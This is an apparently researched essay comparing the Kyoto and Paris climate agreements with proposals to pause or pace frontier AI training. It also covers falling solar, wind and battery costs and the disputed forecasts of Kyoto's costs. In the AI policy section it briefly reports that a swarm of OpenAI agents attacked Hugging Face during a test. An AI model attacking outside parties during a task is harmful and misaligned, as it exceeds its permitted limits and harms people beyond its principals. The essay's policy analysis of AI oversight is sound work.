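# Falling Clean-Energy Costs, Rising AI Pause Costs and the Limits of the Climate Precedent

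## Kyoto, Paris and proposals to pause AI

In the best-known climate agreements, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015, states promised one another to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. In an AI pause, states would promise to stop training AI models more capable than the best that exist. No state has signed such an agreement. People who want a pause and people who doubt that it could happen both look to the climate treaties for evidence, because under either kind of agreement a government restricts a profitable activity at home and the benefit spreads to every state, including those that restrict nothing.

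### The price of a limit and the number of states that accept it

Abatement cost is what a country gives up to cut its emissions by a given amount, compared with not cutting them. Suppose a country generates 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity a year from coal, at $50 each, and releases a tonne of carbon dioxide with every one. Wind power would cost $80 per megawatt-hour and release almost none. Switching then costs $30 for each tonne avoided, or $300 million a year. If wind power falls to $55, the same cut costs $50 million. At $45, the country saves money by switching and has a financial reason to do so even without a treaty. These round numbers leave out the cost of covering windless days. Abatement cost depends as much on the price of coal power as on the price of wind power. If coal power rises to $70 while wind stays at $80, the abatement cost drops to $10 a tonne.

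Participation is the number of states that accept an agreement's obligations. Diplomats can often increase participation by making the obligations less demanding, or make them more demanding by accepting fewer participants. For example, if a treaty led 40 states that produce half of the world's emissions to each emit 10% less than they otherwise would, the world total would fall by 5%. If every state joined a treaty but emitted only 2% less, the total would fall by 2%, less than half as much.

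The gap between how many countries sign an agreement and how much it restrains them could be even wider for AI than for climate. Only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, host companies that train frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. More than a hundred governments could sign a ban on such training without any company in their countries changing its plans.

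### Two climate treaties

States agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro to hold regular conferences on warming. The first, in Berlin in 1995, led to the Kyoto Protocol two years later. Kyoto set legally binding targets only for industrial countries, which together committed to bringing their emissions at least 5% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. China and other developing countries could sign without taking on a target. In *After Paris*, the policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025) recounts that politicians in Washington saw that caps would handicap American industry while China stayed free to fuel its growth with coal, and that the United States never ratified the protocol. Perlo judges that without the United States, the effort to cap emissions was essentially lost.

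Negotiators took another eighteen years to reach a treaty that nearly every state would join. Under the Paris Agreement, each state writes its own pledge, reports on it, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. States are legally required to have a pledge but not to meet its target, which is why Perlo calls the result meagre. China and the United States both joined, though the United States has since left. Comparing Paris with Kyoto by membership alone makes Paris look too successful, because its members chose their own duties, while Kyoto put firm duties on a minority of states.

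### What a pause would stop

Companies train an AI model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips until the model acquires its abilities. Running the finished model for users is called inference. An AI pause is an agreed halt to training models beyond today's most advanced ones, while existing models stay in use. Halting inference too would be much more drastic, because firms, hospitals and schools would lose tools they already have.

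A limit on AI development can even leave users better served for a while. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computing power, that an independent auditor check the figures, and that the companies then shift capacity away from research into more capable models. In its worked example, a company cuts that research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. This would slow development without pausing it. Larsen and Dean, who write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI systems begin improving their successors at a runaway pace, and they expect a year to be too little. Customers would keep the services they have now but wait longer for new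 ones.

A government could also halt its own companies without waiting for other countries. How much it would lose by doing so depends on what rivals do meanwhile. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not train on the outputs of American models and copy proven techniques. The article concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead, because a slower leader also leaves less to copy. But its argument covers limits on computing power and delayed releases, not a complete stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead can cover, and so wants an agreement with China. The two disagree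 mainly about how much time safety needs, rather than about the size of the lead. If it needs many years, ChinaTalk's case for slowing down alone would not be enough.

Individual companies can also pause. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. OpenAI says pausing puts it at a real competitive disadvantage, and complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

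### Proposals and replies up to December 2026

Public calls for a pause go back at least to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. The developers kept training them. In 2026 employees of AI companies made a milder proposal. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported that 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other firms published a joint statement on 28 July. The number of signatories soon reached 1,171. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) the signatories, who include chief scientists of several of these companies, wrote that AI may soon automate AI research, that progress could then outrun human control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international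 effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry must improve its models more slowly, and set out three steps: independent evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. He was moved by two developments: AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he prefers checkpoints, at which a model that reaches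 a set level of capability may advance only with evidence that it is safe.

Donald Trump responded within a day. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres; Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reprints the text. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* treats this as a rejection of Amodei's plan. But in the quoted words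 Guo objects to the talk of rivalry with China, which Amodei's essay does contain, and does not say what Beijing would think of a slowdown that bound both sides.

Eleven days later, on 25 September, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither statement sets any limits. In November Trump and Xi Jinping met again in China. The US treasury secretary said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. During the same visit Trump said he opposed "any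 form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That month Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

Since October the companies have made more specific proposals, but they still do not support a pause. In his 30 November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that careful developers can build AI safely. He instead wants a US law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one, and would let regulators block training or deployment when capability outruns safety. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and, according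 to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI, in its own statement, proposes limits that evolve with confidence in safety, and proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each capability threshold.

Critics who favour a pause think these measures are far too weak. Lifland's group modelled them and, on its median estimates, the 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, while Anthropic's six-week postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The group stresses how uncertain the first figure is, and both depend on its own model of AI progress. The postponement would have so little effect because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research and development at once,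 partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown along the lines of the AI Futures Project's Plan A. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to go a little slower when he ought to stop the car.

Britain has the most active government on this issue, but it cannot settle the matter without the United States. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20, the group of the largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at its November 2027 summit, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. But by 1 September Washington had already decided to press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build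 anything*. Few people know what the compact would contain. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, predicts private talks rather than any substantive step when Britain takes over the G20 presidency this month. The principles that AI executives helped King Charles III launch on 4 December are even further from a treaty, because they are not meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

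### Climate as a precedent

Writers on AI, Perlo among them, have drawn both encouragement and warnings from the climate talks. Perlo notes that governments at the Berlin conference pushed for binding commitments years before scientists had reached a strong consensus on the human causes of warming, and concludes that doubt about AI's dangers does not justify delay. He also wants negotiators to avoid Kyoto's mistake of signing what the US Senate would not accept, and to start drafting an enforceable agreement now, since two decades of conferences would be far too slow for AI. He concedes that the parallel is loose, because a few states control frontier AI while every state emits greenhouse gases, and because the rivalry over AI involves national security in a way that the dispute over China's status as a developing country did not.

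*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate advocacy, offers lessons for campaigners more than for diplomats. Climate advocates long saw China as a wrecker, with some reason, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels, so the essay warns against writing it off on AI. The essay also notes the difference between AI and climate that matters most here. AI has only a handful of frontier developers to restrain, which should make agreement easier, but it also promises large benefits of its own, such as a cure for cancer, which nobody claimed fossil fuels would bring.

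Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became much cheaper after Kyoto as the world built more of them, so a given cut in emissions cost a country less in the 2020s than in 1997. If cheaper cuts made governments more willing to accept limits, climate diplomats had an advantage that AI diplomats may lack. The cost of pausing AI may be rising as companies earn more from AI and more of the economy depends on it. Bloomberg Economics, in figures reported by NDTV, attributes about half of the United States' roughly 2% growth over the past year to AI-related investment. If the cost is rising, a pause would become more expensive each year that AI negotiators waited, whereas climate negotiators who settled for a weak treaty could expect a stronger one to be cheaper later. The climate record would then be a poor guide to what states will accept on AI.

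Each half of the claim could be wrong. Paris lets every member choose its own burden, so countries might have joined whatever the price of solar panels. A pause that leaves existing models in use gives up only the gains from better ones, which need not grow in step with the industry's revenue. The case for a pause also depends on its benefits. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones, but that today's models make the extra time worthwhile. If he is right, a pause now would cost more than one in 2023 but would also help researchers learn more about controlling dangerous models.

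## How solar, wind and batteries became cheap

According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), solar panels have become about 12% cheaper each year since 1990, and so have the frames, wiring and labour needed to turn them into a power station. At that pace, solar equipment that cost $100 in 1997, the year of the Kyoto Protocol, would have cost about $3 in 2025. Wind turbines became about 4% cheaper a year, so $100 of turbines in 1997 would have cost about $32 in 2025. The cost of installing them has not fallen.

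### The experience curve

An experience curve relates the cost of one unit of a technology to the number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

C(x) = C₀ × (x / x₀)^(−b)

Here x₀ is cumulative production at the start, C₀ is the unit cost then, x is cumulative production at a later date, and b sets how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate, the share by which each doubling cuts the cost, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b). For a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. At that rate, a panel that costs $100 at the start costs $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. After ten doublings, cumulative production is 1,024 times its starting level, and a panel costs $100 × 0.8^10, or about $11.

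The result depends heavily on the learning rate. At 34% instead of 20%, ten doublings would leave less than $2 of the original $100. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) gives a rate of about 20% for solar panels since the 1970s. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) estimates 34% for complete solar farms and 25% for onshore wind farms in its latest cost report, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). Its regional estimates for solar run from 15% in Brazil to 49% in Europe. The European figure is probably too high, because it measures falling costs against Europe's own growth, while panel prices fall with the whole world's output, which has grown faster.

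It is also uncertain whether making more panels lowers their cost. Under a rival rule, Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of output. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two rules give almost the same forecasts as long as output grows exponentially, and that they have done about equally well in tests on past data. The difference matters for policy. If cost falls with output, a government that subsidises early buyers makes the technology cheaper for everyone who buys later, but if cost falls with time alone, the subsidy only brings purchases forward to a year when they cost more. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of the Second World War, when governments ordered equipment because they needed it and not because it had become cheap. In that study, extra demand did lower costs,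 but a simple time trend predicted them about as well.

Most technologies have no such curve. Way and colleagues point out that coal, oil and gas cost about as much today, after inflation, as they did 140 years ago, because companies get better at extraction while the easy deposits run out. Carbon capture has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. Solar, wind and batteries are among the few exceptions, and a government that had backed nuclear power or carbon capture in 1997 would not have seen a similar fall in costs.

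### What fell, and by how much

The price of a solar panel is only part of the price of solar power. Analysts usually compare power stations by levelised cost, which spreads the cost of building, financing and running a plant over the electricity it generates:

levelised cost = (I × C + O) / Y

The cost of electricity is (I × C + O) / Y, where I is the outlay per kilowatt of capacity, C is the share of that outlay that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly running cost per kilowatt, and Y is the electricity generated per kilowatt each year. The average solar farm completed in 2025 cost $667 per kilowatt, according to IRENA, and such a farm generates about 1.4 megawatt-hours per kilowatt a year. If investors recover 8% of the outlay each year and upkeep costs another 1%, the electricity costs ($53 + $7) / 1.4, or about $43 per megawatt-hour. IRENA reported an average of $44.

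The best-known series on battery prices is the yearly survey by the research company BloombergNEF, which McKerracher (2025) summarises in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*. It tracks the price of battery packs, excluding the cost of installing them in a car or connecting them to a grid.

| | Unit | 2010 | 2025 | Fall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity from new solar farms | per megawatt-hour | about $410 | $44 | 89% | Dardour and colleagues |
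| Electricity from new onshore wind farms | per megawatt-hour | $114 | $33 | 71% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Electricity from new offshore wind farms | per megawatt-hour | about $210 | $78 | 63% | Dardour and colleagues |
| Lithium-ion battery packs | per kilowatt-hour of storage | $1,474 | $108 | 93% | McKerracher |

The cost of electricity can fall faster or slower than the cost of equipment. Between 2010 and 2025, building an onshore wind farm became 59% cheaper, but its electricity became 71% cheaper because new turbines have longer blades and taller towers. They now generate 36% of what they would if they ran at full power all year, up from 27%. Building a solar farm became about 6% cheaper in 2025, but the electricity still cost $44 per megawatt-hour because investors demanded higher returns and the new farms generated slightly less.

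China pulls these averages down because it built almost two thirds of the world's new solar capacity and three quarters of its new wind capacity in 2025, at lower cost than almost any other country. Without China, the averages would be $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind.

Clean power has also become cheaper relative to fossil fuels. Dardour and colleagues found that more than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 generated electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. One reason is that a shortage of gas turbines, caused partly by demand from data centres, has roughly doubled the cost of building a gas plant. The advantage can disappear where gas is cheap. In the United States, a new gas plant generates power for about $53 per megawatt-hour, while solar power costs nearly twice as much as in China, where it costs $36.

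### Why panels became cheaper

The cost of solar panels fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. To explain the fall, Kavlak and colleagues wrote an equation that adds up three parts of a panel's cost: silicon, other materials such as glass and metal paste, and the costs per panel that shrink as a factory grows, chiefly labour, electricity and machinery. The equation divides the total by the panel's power and by the share of production that is free of defects. They used data for 1980, 2001 and 2012 to calculate how much the change in each variable had contributed.

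Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. If nothing else had changed, this would have cut the cost from about $29 to $18 per watt, since the same glass and silicon would have yielded more power. But the glass and silicon were getting cheaper too, so each gain in efficiency saved less money than it would have at 1980 prices. After adjusting for this overlap, the method attributes about $6 of the $25 fall, or 24%, to efficiency. Cheaper materials other than silicon contributed 22% and cheaper silicon 18%. Using less silicon per panel, through thinner slices and less waste, contributed another 15%.

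After 2001, larger factories were the main cause of the fall in solar panel costs. They accounted for 36% of the fall between 2001 and 2012, three times as much as better efficiency. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 megawatts in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012.

Routine practice on the factory floor seems to have mattered much less than research and factory size, despite the name "experience curve". Kavlak and colleagues see the effect of practice mainly in the shrinking share of defective products, which explains about 7% of the fall in costs. A 2006 study by Gregory Nemet also found a limited role for practice, but it attributed 46% of the fall up to 2001 to larger factories, where Kavlak and colleagues find 8%. Nemet assumed that every cost per panel shrinks as factories grow, whereas Kavlak and colleagues assume that material costs per panel stay the same.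 The exact shares therefore depend on the model. But if research and factory size caused most of the fall, cumulative output was mostly a sign that companies had enough customers to pay for laboratories and large plants.

Wind turbines became cheaper per unit of power mainly by becoming larger, but larger turbines are harder to transport and erect, which has probably kept installation expensive. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so crews can repeat the same simple job on ever larger sites. Baumgärtner and Farmer think this difference explains why installation costs fell for solar farms but not for wind farms.

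### Who paid for the expensive years

Someone had to buy solar panels while they still cost far more than other sources of power. Suppose the world has built 1 gigawatt of solar capacity at $5 per watt, each doubling of capacity cuts the cost by 20%, and solar competes unaided at $1 per watt. The cost reaches $1 after a little more than seven doublings, when the world has built about 148 gigawatts. Until then, buyers together pay about $64 billion more than power from other sources would have cost. Later buyers pay nothing extra, including countries that contributed none of the $64 billion.

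A few governments paid most of this cost. Public laboratories, many of them American, paid for much of the early research. Japan subsidised rooftop panels in the 1990s. Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 required grid companies to buy solar power for twenty years at a fixed price well above the market price, and electricity customers covered the difference through their bills. Kavlak and colleagues conclude that policies of this kind, which create customers, caused a large share of the fall in panel costs, because a growing market gave companies reason to build larger factories and fund their own research. Their estimate assumes that half of the gains from research came from private research, because their data could not separate it from public research.

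Chinese manufacturers entered the world market from about 2007 and expanded on an unprecedented scale. Baumgärtner and Farmer estimate that China accounts for about half of the tenfold fall in the cost of solar electricity since 2006. They also credit China with only 0.05% of the total fall since 1957, when solar electricity cost about 10,000 times as much as it does now, but this figure is misleading because it counts dollars saved. On that measure, a fall from $10 to $1 counts for almost nothing next to the earlier fall from $10,000 to $10, though only the last step made solar power cheaper than coal. The estimate for the period since 2006 is more useful for explaining why countries can afford solar power today.

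China now has more than 90% of the world's capacity to make solar panels. Panel prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling close to cost. Battery prices have fallen too, and in 2025 China made more than twice as many cells for grid storage as the whole world installed. McKerracher argues that thinner profit margins explain only part of the latest fall and that manufacturers have also become more efficient. Once prices are near cost, competition alone cannot keep lowering them, and investment in clean-energy factories has halved since 2023.

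### How far the forecasts missed

The models that governments relied on to estimate the cost of cutting emissions missed most of this fall. Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar farms would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. At the average projected rate, solar capacity that cost $100 to build in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020. It actually cost about $20. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses models of this kind in its reports to governments.

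Much of the error came from limits that the modellers had added by hand. Their models choose the cheapest energy system, so with a steep experience curve they would have switched to solar power faster than anyone could build it. To prevent this, modellers capped the speed of construction and set floors below which costs could not fall. Actual costs then repeatedly fell below those floors. Forecasters may also have been protecting their reputations. An expert told Quartz that they risk ridicule if they predict that something will become 80% cheaper in ten years, as solar power did.

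A forecast published in 2010 that simply extrapolated the experience curve came much closer to the solar costs of 2020 than any of the models did. Researchers have since tested a version that also estimates its own margin of error. Using data for 50 technologies, they made about 6,000 forecasts as if from various past dates, looking up to twenty years ahead, and the errors were about as large as the method had predicted. This is strong evidence that the method works for technologies that already have a record of falling costs, but it would not have helped anyone identify the successful technologies before such a record existed.

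The models have since improved. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 more recent scenarios from 13 models. The scenarios broadly agree with their forecasts for wind. For solar, 85% of the scenarios still project higher costs than their median forecast, but most of the gap disappeared once they corrected the scenarios' outdated starting prices.

Researchers still disagree about whether costs have a floor. Way, Farmer and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they knew of no evidence for one, but Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) expect wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, because installation costs are not falling. They expect solar power to fall to about $8 by 2050, or to $12–15 if construction slows as the market fills up. IRENA's average for onshore wind is already below $35, but China's cheap turbines pull it down, and the average elsewhere is far higher.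 IRENA expects the cost of building a solar farm to fall from $667 per kilowatt to $351 by 2035, and that of an onshore wind farm from $976 to $792. Battery prices may also fall more slowly. They rose in 2022, the only year since 2010 in which they did not fall, as McCarthy (2026) notes in *Chart*. BloombergNEF expected a fall of just 3% in 2026, because of expensive raw materials and tariffs, according to EVMagz (2025).

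### What is still expensive

Levelised cost excludes the cost of supplying power when the sun is down and the wind is still. Batteries have made this much cheaper. Installing a four-hour grid battery cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, 95% less than in 2010. At sunny sites, solar farms with enough batteries to meet demand 95% of the time now supply power for $54–82 per megawatt-hour, down from more than $100 in 2020. That is still more than the $44 average for solar power alone, and another source must cover the remaining 5%. Steady supply also requires a lot of equipment. A project at Al Dhafra in the United Arab Emirates will use 5.2 gigawatts of panels and 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to deliver a steady 1 gigawatt. Wind is harder to back up, because calm weather can last for days. Most technologies designed for long storage still cost more than lithium-ion batteries,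 although outside China compressed air and stored heat are already cheaper for periods beyond eight hours. In many countries developers also wait years for permits and grid connections, and where solar farms are common they sometimes have to switch off at midday because the grid cannot take their power.

Cheap electricity does much less to cut emissions from heavy industry and aviation. Steelmakers use coal to strip oxygen from iron ore as well as to produce heat. Making cement releases carbon dioxide from the limestone itself, so the usual proposal is to capture the gas, but capture technology has not become cheaper in half a century. Karplus (2025), in *International cooperation to keep progress on climate change within reach*, writes that many of the newer ways to cut emissions, especially outside electricity and passenger cars, are still at an early stage. Companies in Sweden and China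 have begun to make iron with hydrogen, and Frankfurt airport is trying out cleaner jet fuel, but some steelmakers have slowed investments announced only a few years ago. Because so few plants are running, output has doubled too few times to bring costs down much.

Electricity from the same wind or solar equipment often costs more in poor countries because lenders charge more there. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, so nearly all of their cost comes at the start, and the price of their electricity depends heavily on the cost of borrowing. Real financing costs range from about 3% a year in countries such as the United States and Australia to more than 10% in the riskiest economies, according to Dardour and colleagues. If the average solar farm described earlier runs for 25 years, its electricity costs about $32 per megawatt-hour with financing at 3% and about $57 at 10%, with the same panels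 and sunlight. Long-term contracts that guarantee a price for the electricity can narrow this gap, because lenders charge less when they can count on a project's income.

Tariffs raise costs wherever governments use them to keep out Chinese equipment. In 2025, battery packs cost $84 per kilowatt-hour in China, 44% more in North America and 56% more in Europe, partly because of tariffs. Karplus reports that analysts expect recent American tariffs to reduce electric car production in the United States, because its carmakers depend on Chinese materials. Chinese manufacturers have less to lose, because the United States buys only 4% of China's exports of electric vehicles and of solar and wind equipment. Building a solar farm in 2025 cost $1,180 per kilowatt in the United States and $533 in China. IRENA attributes the gap to slow permits, crowded grids and the higher cost of everything other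 than the panels.

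## Whether cheaper clean energy widened participation in climate agreements

In 1998, US government forecasts of what the Kyoto Protocol would cost the country varied more than thirtyfold. The American target for 2008–2012 was to keep average emissions 7% below their 1990 level. The Clinton White House's *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* put the cost at $7–12 billion a year, about 0.1% of the economy. A few months later, the government's energy statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), published *Impacts of the Kyoto Protocol on U.S. Energy Markets and Economic Activity*, which estimated a cost in 2010 of $13 billion to $397 billion, or 0.1% to 4.2% of the economy.

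### Why the forecasts of Kyoto's cost disagreed

The forecasters disagreed mostly about where the cuts would take place. Kyoto let an industrial country that cut more than it had promised sell the surplus, as permits, to one that cut less. In the EIA's most expensive case, the United States made the whole cut at home, which required a price of $348 per ton of carbon. That is about $95 per ton of carbon dioxide, since burning a ton of carbon produces 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. The White House assumed that Americans could also buy permits abroad, including from developing countries that had refused targets at Kyoto, and forecast a price of $14–23 per ton of carbon, or about $4–6 per ton of carbon dioxide.

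A single model can produce both high and low carbon prices. The White House used a version of the Second Generation Model, built at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. In the EIA's chapter *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol*, that model gives a price of $221 per ton of carbon if the United States makes all its emissions cuts at home. The price falls to $100 if the country can also buy permits from other industrial countries and count the carbon its forests absorb. Adding developing countries lowers it to the White House's figure.

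Trading also lowered permit prices in other models, though not always by as much. Yellen (1998), who chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers, presented the results of ten modelling teams to Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Janet Yellen*. On average, trade among industrial countries cut the American permit price by 53%, and worldwide trade cut it by 80%. She also warned against proposals by other governments to limit trading. In one model, requiring each country to make two thirds of its cuts at home raised the American price to almost four times its level under unrestricted trading, and the Japanese price to thirteen times.

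Critics thought such a cheap treaty would achieve little. VanDoren, an editor at the libertarian Cato Institute, pointed out that the White House's cost estimate was low because Americans would hardly cut their own emissions, not because they would quickly adopt new technology. Some of the permits for sale would come from Russia, whose emissions had dropped below its target because its economy had collapsed. Yellen replied that if Russia couldn't sell those permits, it would save them and use them later, so a ban on selling them would only delay the emissions.

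The EIA also counted the disruption caused by a sudden rise in energy prices, which many other forecasters left out. In its most expensive case, the economy in 2010 was $437 billion smaller, in 1996 dollars, but only $79–94 billion of this was a lasting loss of productive capacity. The rest came from workers and factories standing idle while the economy adjusted. The government could reduce that part by choosing carefully how to return the revenue from carbon permits. In a case where the United States cut domestic emissions to 3% below the 1990 level, the yearly cost was $283 billion if the revenue paid for an income tax cut and $128 billion if it paid for a payroll tax cut, which would have lowered employers' costs and so restrained prices.

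The Alliance to Save Energy's *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) argued that the EIA had ignored energy efficiency. The White House left some savings out of its headline figure. It estimated that cleaner air alone would offset about a quarter of the cost.

*Requiem for Kyoto*, by Nordhaus and Boyer, estimated that the treaty would cost the world $716 billion in present value, which gives less weight to later costs. The United States would bear almost two thirds of this cost, and the worldwide benefits would be worth only a seventh of it. The total is not comparable with the White House's yearly figure, but the conclusion was more damaging than a high cost alone would have been, because it implied that even a modest cost could exceed the benefits.

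None of these forecasts depended on solar and wind power becoming cheap. The EIA expected renewable sources to supply 9% of American electricity in 2020 without a climate policy, and up to 22% with a carbon price of about $300 per ton. The actual share in 2020 was about 20%, without a national carbon price. The agency also expected that, without a policy, energy emissions in 2020 would be 43% above their 1990 level, but in 2019, before the pandemic, they were about 2% above it. Cheap natural gas and slower growth in energy demand explain much of the difference, so renewables account for only part of it. Still, the forecasts that senators read in 1998 greatly exaggerated how much an emissions limit would have cost two decades later.

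### The American and Canadian decisions

In July 1997, before diplomats met in Kyoto, the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The resolution opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that would bind industrial countries without setting specific commitments for developing countries over the same period. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol but said he would not ask the Senate to approve it without meaningful participation by key developing countries.

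These two conditions overlapped, because the low American cost depended on buying permits from countries such as China, which had to accept a limit before they could sell any. If they stayed out, the treaty would cover fewer emissions and cost Americans several times as much. Members of Congress also doubted the low figure. At a House Commerce Committee hearing, one member cited studies projecting that up to 2 million Americans would lose their jobs, and complained that White House lawyers would not let Congress have copies of the papers behind the administration's estimate.

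In March 2001 President George W. Bush wrote to four senators that he opposed Kyoto on grounds of fairness and cost, because it exempted 80% of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the economy. *Alternatives to Kyoto* (2007) argues that the election of 2000 made less difference than Bush's critics thought, because Al Gore could not have persuaded two thirds of the Senate either. The Senate's 95 to 0 vote supports that view. Somewhat lower costs would probably not have persuaded that Senate to ratify.

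Canada is a better test of the effect of cost, because it had already joined. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but by 2009 they were about 17% above it, partly because of growing oil production. In December 2011 the environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said meeting the target would cost C$14 billion, or C$1,600 per family, and objected that the money would go to other countries for permits without cutting Canada's emissions. Leaving also spared Canada the penalty for missing its target, which was to make up the shortfall in the next period with a 30% surcharge.

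Canada did not leave the climate talks, however. Early in 2010 the same government had pledged to cut emissions by 17% from their 2005 level by 2020, matching the US pledge. Meeting this target would have left Canadian emissions slightly above their 1990 level, and there was no penalty for missing it. Canada rejected the expensive obligation and kept the softer one it had chosen, although solar panels were quickly getting cheaper.

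### Prices and membership from Kyoto to the 2035 pledges

The table lists the main climate conferences alongside the cost of clean equipment. It applies Baumgärtner and Farmer's average yearly rates of decline to equipment that cost $100 in 1997. The actual price of solar panels fell less evenly, and dropped especially fast after 2008.

| Year | Solar equipment | Wind turbines | What governments accepted |
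|---|---|---|---|
| 1997, Kyoto | $100 | $100 | Binding targets for industrial countries only |
| 2009, Copenhagen | $22 | $61 | Voluntary pledges by most large emitters |
| 2015, Paris | $10 | $48 | Self-written pledges by nearly every country |
| 2021, Glasgow | $5 | $38 | Stronger pledges for 2030 from many countries |
| 2025, deadline for 2035 pledges | $3 | $32 | Pledges that mostly came late |

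The decisive change in participation came at the Copenhagen summit in 2009, before solar power was competitive almost anywhere, although the table at first seems to show that cheaper equipment brought countries in. At the summit, governments failed to agree on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, so a group of leaders wrote a short accord instead, under which each country would announce its own target. Within a few months, countries responsible for more than 80% of the world's emissions had filed pledges, including the United States, China and India. In 2010, electricity from a new solar farm still cost more than nine times as much as in 2025, and onshore wind power was more expensive than coal in most places.

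Participation in binding limits shrank over the same years. Nordhaus calculated that Kyoto's original limits applied to countries that produced 65% of the world's emissions in 1990. By 2002, the American withdrawal and growth elsewhere had reduced the share to 32%. Nordhaus expected strict enforcement only in the industries covered by the European Union's emissions market, which produced about 8% of the world's emissions. When governments agreed in 2012 to extend Kyoto to 2020, Japan, Russia and New Zealand declined new targets, and the countries that accepted them produced only about 15% of the world's emissions. Solar equipment then cost about a seventh of what it had in 1997. If falling costs had been the main influence on participation, more countries should have accepted binding targets in 2012 than in 1997.

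### Why nearly every state joined Paris

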